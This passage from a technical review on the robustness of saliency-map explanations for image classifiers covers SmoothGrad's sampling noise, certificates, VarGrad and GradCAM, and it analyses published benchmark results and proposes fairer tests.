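$$\delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right)$$

Counting the pixels that must stay ahead gives a guaranteed minimum overlap between the top $k$ pixels before and after any such perturbation. With $\sigma = 0.15$, a pixel that is important in 80 percent of the copies stays ahead of one that is important in 10 percent for any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.16. In practice, these percentages are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee must allow for sampling error and holds only with a chosen high probability.

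Levine and colleagues report useful certificates for Sparsified SmoothGrad on ImageNet, but vacuous ones for two variants that average scaled or squared gradients. A likely reason is that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, as Smilkov and colleagues observed. When these pixels set the scale, the averages for most other pixels are close to zero, and the allowance for sampling error can be larger than the differences between them. Sparsified SmoothGrad sets every value to 0 or 1 before averaging, which prevents a few extreme gradients from dominating.

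Pixel-level certificates, which date from 2025, guarantee the label of each pixel instead of the overlap of whole maps. Each noisy copy labels every pixel as important or unimportant, and the final map uses the majority label. If a share $p$ of the copies agrees with the majority, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change that pixel's label. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the radius is about 0.19 for a pixel with 90 percent agreement and 0.04 for one with 60 percent. Pixels without a clear enough majority get no certificate. The argument doesn't depend on gradients, so it works for any method that turns an image into a map. That includes a constant map, which gets certificates for every pixel at any radius.

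The radii are small compared with the attacks described earlier. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation whose L2 norm is more than 60 times the radius for 90 percent agreement. To certify a pixel against that change at 90 percent agreement, $\sigma$ would have to be about 9.5 times the entire pixel range, and the noisy copies would retain almost nothing of the image.

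## When does SmoothGrad's own noise make the maps diverge?

Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same image give slightly different maps, because each run adds new random noise to its copies of the image. A robustness test that redraws the noise for every map counts this difference as instability. If the test changes the image very little, the redrawn noise can account for most of the measured instability, and SmoothGrad can look less stable than the plain gradient map. There is little published evidence that this happens in practice, and SmoothGrad is the more stable of the two in most evaluations.

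Whether the two maps use the same SmoothGrad noise matters more than how much the test's change and SmoothGrad's noise add up. If the test adds uniform noise of up to 0.02 to each pixel value and SmoothGrad uses $\sigma = 0.15$, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1504. The noisy copies of the changed image are hardly any further from the original than the noisy copies of the original itself, so these sizes don't support the idea that the maps diverge because the combined noise moves the network's inputs further from the original.

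### How fresh noise adds to the difference

The sampling noise in a SmoothGrad map made from $n$ copies averages to zero over many runs, and its expected squared L2 norm is $V(x)/n$, where

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\big\|\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon) - \nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

is the total variance of the gradient under the noise, added up over all pixels. If the maps of $x$ and $x'$ use independent noise, the products of the two sampling errors average to zero, which leaves

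$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{M}_c(x') - \hat{M}_c(x)\big\|^2 = \big\|\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x') - \nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x)\big\|^2 + \frac{V(x) + V(x')}{n}$$

The first term is the real change in the map. It shrinks as the two images approach each other, because the exact smoothed gradient changes at a bounded rate. The second term remains even when $x'$ and $x$ are the same image, so the maps still typically differ by $\sqrt{2V(x)/n}$.

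Max-Sensitivity therefore has a floor that remains however small the perturbation radius is. The local Lipschitz estimate divides this floor by the size of the input change, so the estimate grows without limit as the radius goes to zero. Once sampling noise dominates, halving the radius doubles the estimate.

SmoothGrad draws new noise each time it computes a map, unless the code resets the random number generator before each one. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, for instance, recomputes the map for each of 50 perturbed versions of an image, so without a reset, each SmoothGrad map would use different noise. Setting a seed once at the start of the program makes the whole experiment repeatable, but successive maps still use different parts of the random sequence.

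Sarpong and Commey say a main motivation for SmoothGrad is that the plain gradient lacks continuity and Lipschitz stability. The exact smoothed gradient has both properties if the gradient is bounded, but a map computed with fresh noise each time has neither, because the same image can produce many different maps.

### A one-pixel example

The function $f(x) = |x|$ shows how large the effect can be. In this example, $\sigma = 0.1$, $n = 50$, and the input moves from 0.05 to 0.052. The plain gradient stays at 1 because both points are positive. The exact smoothed gradient rises from 0.383 to 0.397, a change of 0.014, which is 7 times the change in the input.

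Each noisy copy has a gradient of either 1 or $-1$, so the variance is one minus the square of the average. That gives 0.853 at the first point and 0.842 at the second. With fresh noise, the root-mean-square difference between the two maps is

$$\sqrt{0.014^2 + \frac{0.853 + 0.842}{50}} \approx 0.185$$

Dividing by the input change of 0.002 gives a ratio of about 92. Almost all of it comes from sampling noise, which would be there even if the input hadn't changed. It takes about 8,600 copies to reduce the sampling noise to the size of the real change.

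Reporting the largest distance from several draws raises the result further, because it selects the most extreme sampling errors. The increase is smaller for a full image when many pixels contribute to the sampling noise, because their random errors partly even out and every draw gives a similar distance.

#### Using the same noise for both maps

Alternatively, we can draw 50 noise values once and add the same ones to both inputs. A copy then contributes to the difference between the maps only if it falls on opposite sides of zero for the two inputs. This requires a noise value between $-0.052$ and $-0.05$, which occurs 0.7 percent of the time. In about 70 percent of sets of 50 values, no copy crosses zero, so the two maps are identical. In most of the others, one copy crosses and the maps differ by $2/50 = 0.04$.

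| Map | Average change | Root-mean-square change | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact smoothed gradient | 0.014 | 0.014 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad, fresh noise | 0.147 | 0.185 | 73 |
| SmoothGrad, same noise | 0.014 | 0.027 | 7 |

Using the same noise for both inputs brings the average ratio back to that of the exact smoothed gradient. In general, it replaces $V(x) + V(x')$ in the formula with the variance, across noisy copies, of the difference between the two inputs' gradients. This variance is about 60 times smaller than the sum in the example, and it goes to zero as the inputs approach each other, so the floor disappears.

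Even with shared noise, the SmoothGrad map of a ReLU network isn't smooth, because it averages 50 maps that each jump at region borders. The jumps are 50 times smaller than in a single gradient map, but there are more of them, and a search for the worst ratio can still find one.

The right kind of noise depends on the question. Shared noise isolates the effect of changing the image, which is what explanation robustness means. Fresh noise also includes SmoothGrad's random variation between runs, which a user would notice even when reopening the same image.

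### When is the plain gradient steadier?

In the example, the plain gradient is more stable than SmoothGrad because the test never crosses a border. If the input instead moves from $-0.05$ to 0.05, which does cross one, the plain gradient changes by 2, while SmoothGrad with 50 copies and fresh noise typically changes by about 0.79. Nearly all of that 0.79 comes from the change in the input rather than from the fresh noise.

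If we ignore the real change in the smoothed map, SmoothGrad with fresh noise scores worse than the plain gradient when the plain gradient changes by less than $\sqrt{2V/n}$. With 50 copies, this threshold is a fifth of $\sqrt{V}$, the typical distance between the gradient at one noisy copy and the average gradient over all of them. In a ReLU network, a small enough perturbation almost never crosses a border between linear regions, so there is some radius below which the plain gradient scores better. Two studies of the same network could therefore rank the two methods in opposite orders because they chose different radii.

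For normalized maps, the size of the sampling noise relative to the map matters. Let $\rho$ be the typical cosine similarity between the gradients at two noisy copies of one image. Two SmoothGrad maps of that image, each with $n$ fresh copies, then have a cosine similarity of roughly

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The table converts this into the L2 distance between two unit-norm maps of the same unchanged image. One copy corresponds to comparing two single gradients:

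| Copies | Distance if $\rho = 0.03$ | Distance if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The 0.03 column may be the more realistic one for ordinary image classifiers. In the noise test by Bansal and colleagues, these networks' plain gradient maps had an average rank correlation below 0.03, and cosine similarity is also near zero when two maps have little in common. On such a network, two SmoothGrad maps made from 50 noisy copies each would be far apart even without a test perturbation. They would still be closer together than two plain gradient maps that a perturbation has made almost unrelated. Sampling noise can thus give SmoothGrad a poor score without making it worse than the plain gradient.

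### Experiments with different numbers of copies

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, measured how the distance between maps depends on the number of noisy copies. They trained small networks, with 10 units per hidden layer, on three datasets. One was simulated and had two features, one had 15 features about Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, and one had 11 features about visits to online shops.

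For each test input, they drew 10 neighbours by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature. They explained the input and its neighbours using SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$, took the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the input's explanation and a neighbour's, and averaged it over the test set. This average fell towards zero on all three datasets as the number of copies increased, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at around 200 copies.

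The derivation above predicts this decline if each explanation uses fresh noise. The neighbours lie ten times closer to the original than the noisy copies do, so the exact smoothed gradient should barely change between them. If an input and its neighbours had shared the same noise, the distance should have been small even with few copies.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same test on C-LIME, a variant of LIME that fits a linear model to the network's outputs at the noisy copies. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation when both methods use the same Gaussian noise. With a limited number of copies, though, SmoothGrad was steadier and levelled off sooner. This difference must come from how accurately each method estimates that shared explanation.

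On the bankruptcy data, SmoothGrad needed fewer copies to converge when the noise variance was 0.01 or 0.1 than when it was 1. It converged more slowly on a network with 86 percent accuracy than on one with 96 percent. These networks are very small, so the figure of 200 copies is not a recommendation for images.

They also prove how many copies are enough to bring the map within a distance $\epsilon$ of the exact smoothed gradient with probability $1 - \delta$. For $d$ features and gradients with a norm of at most $G$, the number is proportional to

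$$\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies, as the formula $V/n$ also implies. Their proof bounds each feature's error separately, which by itself would require about $d$ times as many copies. The stated number is still enough, because the total variance $V$ can't exceed $G^2$ however many features there are. But their limit on how fast the exact map can change, $G/(2\sigma)$, is too low. For $|x|$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit would be 5, but the ratio in the example is 7.

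For image networks, the closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who compared SmoothGrad maps made from 50 noisy copies of an image with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies of the same image. They used $\sigma = 0.15$ throughout. The maps were almost identical for adversarially trained networks but differed more for ordinary ones. Between 50 and 800 copies, the L1 difference was over five times as large for the ordinary ResNet-50 as for the adversarially trained one. Because the image was the same, the whole difference was sampling noise, most of it from the map with 50 copies.

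Fifty copies is still a common choice. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages about 50 copies with $\sigma$ between 5 and 20 percent of the pixel range, partly because Smilkov and colleagues recommended it and partly because the resulting maps looked good. Maps can look good with far fewer copies than are needed to make the sampling noise small enough for a test with a tiny radius.

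Averaging more noisy copies also smooths the maps, which can make them more similar to unrelated maps. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, the SSIM between the ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps and the adversarially trained ResNet-50's plain gradient maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4. They warn that this could mislead users, because the two networks are different classifiers. In a robustness test, a higher SSIM may therefore partly reflect smoother maps, not just a more accurate estimate.

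### When the noise is too strong

SmoothGrad's noise can also cause problems by moving the copies too far from the original image. With a large $\sigma$, the copies no longer resemble the photographs in the training data, and the network may assign many of them to another class.

This mainly affects what the map means. It doesn't by itself make two maps diverge, because the noisy copies of two similar images still cover almost the same region when they leave the training distribution. Wang and colleagues conclude that making a map significantly more robust than the plain gradient can require a higher $\sigma$. But they analyze the exact smoothed gradient, and estimating it from a finite number of copies can reverse that conclusion.

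In the $|x|$ example, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the exact map steadier. Between inputs 0.05 and 0.052, the ratio of map change to input change falls from 7 to 1.6. But the exact map at 0.05 also shrinks, from 0.383 to 0.080, because positive and negative gradients now nearly cancel. The sampling noise from 50 copies barely rises, from 0.131 to 0.141, but it goes from about a third of the map's value to almost twice it, so even the sign is unreliable. Restoring the original relative noise would take about 27 times as many copies. Normalization makes the problem visible because it enlarges both the small average and the sampling noise.

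Noise that changes the predicted class can add to this if the map uses the softmax probability instead of the logit, as Bansal and colleagues do. The gradient of the probability is small wherever the probability is close to 0 or 1, so a few noisy copies near a decision boundary can supply most of the average. If one copy in 50 has a substantial gradient on average, a run of 50 has about a 36 percent chance of including none. Two runs can then give very different maps even though the exact smoothed gradient is stable.

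### Why VarGrad is a special case

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but keeps what SmoothGrad tries to average away. For a smooth network and small noise, its value for pixel $i$ is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the class score. A linear score gives a VarGrad map of zeros, and a sharply curved one gives large values. The method thus measures how fast the gradient changes around the image, so there is no reason to expect it to inherit SmoothGrad's stability. Its entries add up to $V$, the total variance that determines SmoothGrad's sampling noise.

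Squaring also makes VarGrad more sensitive to rare, extreme gradients. Suppose 49 of 50 copies have a derivative of 0 at some pixel and the other has a derivative of 10. SmoothGrad gives the pixel 0.2 and VarGrad gives it 1.96. If the nonzero derivative is 100, SmoothGrad's value rises tenfold, to 2, and VarGrad's a hundredfold, to 196. The whole map can depend on whether a particular draw includes such a copy.

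In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, VarGrad has a mean Max-Sensitivity of 73.5 on Swin-B, the worst score of any method on any network. Swin-B is a vision transformer that exchanges information between patches only within square windows, and shifts the grid of windows by a fixed amount in alternate layers. SmoothGrad, which averages the same kind of noisy gradients, scores 0.64 on Swin-B. On five of the other seven networks, VarGrad scores between 0.61 and 0.86, about the same as the plain gradient.

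Nishankar and colleagues attribute the high mean to a few images with extreme gradient variance. But for so few images to raise the mean that much, their scores must be far above 224, the largest possible difference between two rescaled maps, as the extreme GradCAM++ scores are. The mean shows that something went wrong on Swin-B, but it doesn't measure how much less stable VarGrad is there.

They suggest that this happened on Swin-B because VarGrad's noise might push tokens, the internal representations of patches, across the hard boundary between two windows, causing abrupt jumps in the gradient. They say they did not measure this. Pixel noise can't move a token into another window, because the token's window depends on its patch's position in the image, and noise changes only the patch's contents.

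Windows could still contribute in another way, for example by concentrating the gradient on a few patches. Recording the gradient's size for each noisy copy would show whether rare extreme values are the cause, and comparing patches near window edges with those in the middle would show whether the windows matter. Whatever the cause, the result concerns a variance, so it is not evidence that SmoothGrad's average diverges.

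### Do evaluations rank SmoothGrad below the plain gradient?

Occasionally, but none of the results below shows that sampling noise was the reason. The clearest case comes from Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, who attacked plain and smoothed gradient maps of four networks. One network had ordinary training and three had training intended to make predictions or maps more robust. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and IGR encourages maps to keep the same direction under attack. Kendall's rank correlation measures how often two maps put a pair of pixels in the same order. Each cell gives the score without and with smoothing, and higher is steadier:

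| Training | Top-k overlap | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.345 → 0.385 | 0.150 → 0.167 |
| IG-NORM | 0.658 → 0.626 | 0.471 → 0.424 |
| TRADES | 0.645 → 0.608 | 0.464 → 0.412 |
| IGR | 0.835 → 0.836 | 0.755 → 0.757 |

Smoothing made the maps steadier on the ordinary network, less steady on two of the robust networks, and almost no different on the third, the IGR network. Sampling noise could explain the two declines, because a fixed amount of noise has a larger effect on maps that were already fairly steady. But the IGR network had the steadiest maps, so this explanation works only if its gradients also vary less under the noise.

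Wang and Kong's method also differs from SmoothGrad in drawing noise uniformly from an L2 ball instead of using Gaussian noise. In an illustration, they compare Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ to a ball of radius $\sqrt{3}\sigma$, or about 0.35. The two have the same spread for a single pixel value. But for a 224-by-224 colour image, a point in that ball typically changes each value by only about 0.0009, or a quarter of a brightness level, which is over 200 times weaker than the Gaussian noise. If their attacks used a similar radius, the losses are very weak evidence about SmoothGrad at its usual settings.

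*Finding the right XAI method* (2023) compares explanations of two networks that predict the decade from a map of global temperatures. It measures stability with the local Lipschitz estimate and Avg-Sensitivity, rescaled so that a random saliency map scores 0 and a perfectly stable one scores 1. On a fully connected network, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93, and SmoothGrad was not significantly better than the plain gradient. On a convolutional network, SmoothGrad was more stable. The paper suggests that noise in the climate data made it hard to choose a good $\sigma$ for the fully connected network.

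Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, criticizes SmoothGrad's robustness but reports no new measurements. He cites Agarwal and colleagues as finding that robustness is sensitive to variance in the data. But they changed the variance of the noise added to the inputs, and they present their results as evidence that SmoothGrad is robust.

SmoothGrad inherits some instability from the saliency method it averages, however carefully the noise is drawn. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the network's first layer to compensate, so the predictions stay the same. Plain gradient maps also stay the same, but gradient × input maps change, whether or not SmoothGrad is applied.

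By contrast, Nishankar and colleagues found SmoothGrad steadier than the plain gradient on all eight networks, with scores 1.9 to 3.9 times lower. They used a fixed seed of 0 but don't state $n$, $\sigma$ or whether they reset the seed before each map. Their timings suggest a small $n$, since SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per map, compared with 32 for the plain gradient and 480 for integrated gradients, which averages many gradients. If they reset the seed, every map used the same noise, and the benchmark didn't test whether fresh noise makes the maps diverge. Otherwise, SmoothGrad was steadier despite a lot of sampling noise.

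There is therefore little evidence that SmoothGrad's noise compounds the test perturbation. Fresh noise does increase the measured distance, and at a small enough radius it can make SmoothGrad score worse than the plain gradient of a ReLU network. At the radii researchers normally use, the plain gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually changes so much that SmoothGrad still scores better.

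### What a fair test needs

The simplest control is to run SmoothGrad twice on the unchanged image with different noise. The distance between the two maps comes from the noise alone, so a test score close to it provides almost no evidence about the effect of the perturbation. Both comparisons should use the same $n$, $\sigma$ and normalization. If the test reports a maximum, both should take it over the same number of draws.

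Running the main test with both shared and fresh noise separates the effect of the input change from the effect of SmoothGrad's noise. Shared noise means adding the same noise arrays to both images, which requires storing the arrays or resetting the seed before every map. One set of noise values can be unrepresentative, so the shared-noise test should be repeated with several sets.

For raw maps, it is possible to estimate the real change without any bias from sampling noise. Compute the difference between the maps of $x$ and $x'$ twice, using two independent sets of noise, $A$ and $B$, and multiply the results:

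$$D = \big(\hat{M}_A(x') - \hat{M}_A(x)\big)^{\top}\big(\hat{M}_B(x') - \hat{M}_B(x)\big)$$

The errors in $A$ and $B$ are independent, so the expected value of $D$ equals the squared change in the exact smoothed gradient. A single value of $D$ can be negative, so it works best averaged over many images. $D$ doesn't work for maps that have been normalized or converted to absolute values, because neither operation keeps the errors centred on zero.

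Varying the settings helps show whether sampling noise dominates. If it does, quadrupling the number of noisy copies should halve the distance between the maps, and halving the perturbation radius should leave the distance unchanged. If neither happens, much of the difference is probably real. The test should also vary $\sigma$ and report what share of the noisy copies keep the original class, because SmoothGrad may be averaging over images that the network classifies differently even when the perturbed image keeps its class.

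An attacker who knows the noise can find a perturbation that exploits those particular 50 noisy copies, much as a model can overfit a small training set. Testing an attack therefore requires recomputing both maps with the same new noise to see whether the perturbation also changes the exact smoothed gradient.

Finally, the plain gradient must be tested on the same perturbations at the same radii, and the results should include the spread across images. *FRInGe* reports the median Max-Sensitivity over 64 images and half the interquartile range, because a few difficult images can distort a mean. For SmoothGrad, the spread across repeated noise draws on the same image is just as important, since it shows how much the score would change if the test were rerun.

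## Why does GradCAM appear more robust, and when does it fail?

GradCAM often scores about as well as SmoothGrad on robustness, though it adds no noise and needs only one forward and one backward pass. It builds its map from the activations of a late layer, which change continuously with the image, whereas the gradients of a ReLU network jump. GradCAM also uses gradients, but in many networks these are the same for every image. Its maps are also very coarse, and coarse maps get better scores on most robustness measures, whichever method produces them. GradCAM loses its advantage on some transformers, and its variant GradCAM++ can fail completely.

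### How GradCAM works

Each feature map in a convolutional network records how strongly some pattern, such as fur or the rim of a wheel, is present at each location. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a late layer with $Z$ locations. GradCAM gives each feature map a weight by averaging the class score's gradients over all locations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

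It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells.

For example, suppose a layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & -0.1\\ 0.5 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.6 & 0.2\\ -0.4 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

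The gradients average 0.5 for the first map and $-0.25$ for the second, so

$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.5\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad L = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose a tiny change to the image leaves the activations unchanged but changes the first map's gradients to 0.1 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.9 and 0.3 in the bottom row. Every gradient is different, but the average is still 0.5, so the GradCAM map stays the same. If we instead multiplied each activation by the gradient at its own location, the top row would go from $(3.6, 0.2)$ to $(0.4, 1.8)$, and the most important cell would move from the left to the right.

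Activation weighting means building a saliency map from activations as well as gradients or weights. Its informal name, "class-activation regularization", is misleading because regularization usually means a penalty during training, like the curvature penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues. GradCAM explains a trained network without changing its weights.

### Where the stability comes from

ResNet-50 and many other networks average each of the last feature maps over all locations and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages:

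$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is therefore $w_k/Z$ at every location and for every image. This makes GradCAM's weights constant, so the jumps that make the plain gradient map fragile can't affect them. The map depends on the image only through the activations, which remain continuous when a ReLU switches. Before normalization, the GradCAM map in this case has a finite Lipschitz constant, unlike the plain gradient map of the same network.

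In these networks, the cells also add up to $S_c - b$ before the final ReLU. An attacker who leaves the class score unchanged can therefore still alter the map by moving importance from one cell to another, but can't change this total.

Other networks have more layers between the feature maps and the score. VGG16 has three fully connected layers there, so its gradients vary with the location and the image. Stopping at a late layer still helps, because the gradient passes through far fewer ReLUs than it would going all the way back to the pixels. Averaging over locations also helps. If the gradients at 49 locations fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only a seventh as much. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the averaging cancels oscillations in the gradient.

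The final ReLU hides any change in a cell whose total stays negative. In the example above, the bottom-right total could go from $-1$ to $-0.1$ without affecting the map. But the ReLU can also make a normalized map less stable. If nearly every total is negative and the few positive ones are small, rescaling enlarges them along with any change in them.

### How much comes from the coarse grid?

For a 224-by-224 image, ResNet-50's last feature maps are 7 by 7, so GradCAM computes 49 values, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A plain gradient map has a separate value for each of the 50,176 pixels.

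Averaging over such large blocks would tend to improve any map's score. Suppose a slowly varying pattern makes up 10 percent of a gradient map's squared norm, and the rest is noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and redrawn after each perturbation. Two such maps have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and, when scaled to unit norm, are 1.34 apart. Averaging each block of 1,024 pixels raises the similarity to 0.99 and reduces the distance to 0.13, although the underlying gradients are no more stable. The noise in real gradient maps isn't independent from pixel to pixel, so the gain would be smaller.

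*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) suggests that this smoothness may be one reason GradCAM maps agreed with each other more closely than LIME maps did. However, GradCAM maps from different network designs showed only low to moderate agreement on average, so coarse maps don't necessarily match.

When the input changes slightly, a coarse heatmap does stay the same on the screen, but this only shows that the same large block matters, not which pixels inside it do. The stability that comes from continuous activations and constant weights is different, because it results from how GradCAM builds its explanation and doesn't depend on enlarging the grid.

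Several changes to a robustness test would separate these effects, and none requires retraining the network:

| Change to the test | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Average every method's map over the same 7-by-7 cells, then enlarge them all the same way | Resolution |
| After the perturbation, update only the activations, then only the weights | Activations and weights |
| Multiply each activation by the gradient at its own location | Spatial averaging |
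| Leave out the final ReLU | Discarding negative evidence |
| Use an earlier layer and average its map down to 7 by 7 | Depth of the layer |

It would also help to compare each score with the typical distance between the same method's maps of unrelated photographs. Suppose a perturbation moves a coarse map by 0.1 and a fine one by 0.5. If maps of unrelated photographs are typically 0.2 apart for the coarse method and 1.4 apart for the fine one, the coarse map has moved half that distance and the fine one about a third. The coarse method is then less robust by this standard, despite its better raw score.

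### Convolutional networks

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), Li, Bai and colleagues measured Max-Sensitivity on 50 photographs with a perturbation radius of 0.2. The score, averaged over ResNet-50 and VGG16, was 0.168 for the plain gradient, 0.116 for integrated gradients, 0.013 for GradCAM and 0.002 for RISE. They suggest that GradCAM benefits from using the last convolutional layer, and that the plain gradient and integrated gradients do worse because they keep negative gradients.

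GradCAM and the plain gradient differ by a factor of 13 here, but only by a factor of about 3 on ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. The scale of the maps may explain part of this discrepancy, because Li and colleagues' formula, unlike the benchmark, has no normalization.

GradCAM was among the steadiest methods on ResNet-50 but not on VGG16, where RISE and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, did best. This could be because VGG16's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, while ResNet-50's have 7 by 7. But VGG16 also has the fully connected layers that make GradCAM's weights vary, and the comparison can't separate the two possible causes. In a smaller test on VGG16 with five photographs, the ranking of the methods changed as the perturbation radius grew.

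A method could also score well because its maps hardly depend on the network. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones. When only the final classifier was random, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.39 for GradCAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was random, it was 0.18 for GradCAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad. GradCAM's maps were therefore far from constant, at least in this test of 40 images and one network. The correlation of 0.39 also suggests how much of GradCAM's pattern comes from the activations alone, since a random classifier doesn't provide meaningful weights for them.

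### Transformers

The eight networks in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues include ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, whose attention is global, and Swin-B, whose attention stays within local windows. The others also use some form of attention:

- PVT-v2 compresses the tokens before they exchange information.
- MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolutions.
- MaxViT-S alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid that spans the image.
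- EfficientViT, in the sizes B1 and B2, has global attention like ViT-B/16 but replaces the softmax with a cheaper linear formula.

The means below cover 1,000 images and the medians come from the separate rerun on 100. All are Max-Sensitivity scores, so lower is steadier:

| Network | Plain gradient, mean | GradCAM, mean | GradCAM, median | GradCAM++, mean | GradCAM++, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
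| ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.69 | 1.94 | 0.24 | 17.18 | 2.03 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

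On the first five networks, GradCAM's mean is about a third to a sixth of the plain gradient's, so using a transformer does not by itself make GradCAM fail.

#### Linear attention

On both EfficientViT networks, GradCAM's mean is higher than the plain gradient's. Its medians there are also more than four times as high as on Swin-B, so a few extreme images can't fully explain the high means. EfficientViT's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, the same as Swin-B's, so a coarse grid is not enough to make GradCAM stable.

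Nishankar and colleagues found that GradCAM's brightest pixel on EfficientViT-B2 fell inside the object's bounding box in 55 percent of images, less often than a random pixel would. They attribute these misses to EfficientViT's last features, whose strength varies less across the image than that of Swin-B's. Over 20 images, the standard deviation of this strength was 29 percent of the mean on EfficientViT and 56 percent on Swin-B.

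Flat features could also explain the instability, although the benchmark did not test this. If every feature map is nearly uniform, positive and negative contributions can almost cancel at every location. The ReLU then leaves a small remainder, and normalization enlarges it.

#### ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 computes the class score from an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. It doesn't average its last features over the image, so the patch tokens in the last layer don't affect the score. GradCAM has to use the input to the last block instead, so its weights depend on the attention pattern and therefore on the image.

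GradCAM's high mean score on this network is weak evidence of instability because it fell so far in the rerun. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, provide an independent test using 43 photographs that ViT-B/16 classified as beagles and 49 that it classified as school buses. They added noise or changed the brightness and, when the class stayed the same, scored each method by the Jaccard index of its most important regions before and after the change. The regions covered about a quarter of the image on average, so two random regions of that size would score about 0.14.

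The last column measures whether the region matters to the network. It gives how much more often the prediction changed when pixels from another image replaced the region than when they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere. LeGrad is a method designed for vision transformers. Each cell gives the result for beagles and then for school buses:

| Method | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | 10% darker | 10% brighter | Extra changes of class (points) |
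|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 72 / 74 |
| Attention rollout | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 15 / 3 |
| GradCAM | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 14 / 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.67 | 50 / 37 |

GradCAM was steadier than integrated gradients but much less steady under noise than LeGrad and attention rollout. GradCAM works on the same grid of 14 by 14 patches as those two, so resolution can't explain the differences among the three. The size of the input change doesn't explain the results either. A 10 percent change in brightness shifts a mid-grey pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the standard deviation of the stronger noise, but the noise moved GradCAM's region much more.

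GradCAM's stability on this network was of little use, because the region it highlighted mattered less to the prediction than the region integrated gradients highlighted. Its scores were also barely better than chance at separating pixels inside the object's bounding box from those outside. Nishankar and colleagues got a better result, finding GradCAM's brightest pixel inside the box for 93 percent of images. They used differently trained weights and checked only that pixel, so the two results are hard to compare.

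*Explaining AI-Image Detection* found no clear advantage for GradCAM. Applied to a vision transformer, GradCAM scored about as poorly on sensitivity as two other gradient-based methods, GradCAM++ and integrated gradients. Its infidelity was 2.14, worse than the 1.1 to 1.2 of constant maps.

### Why GradCAM++ breaks down

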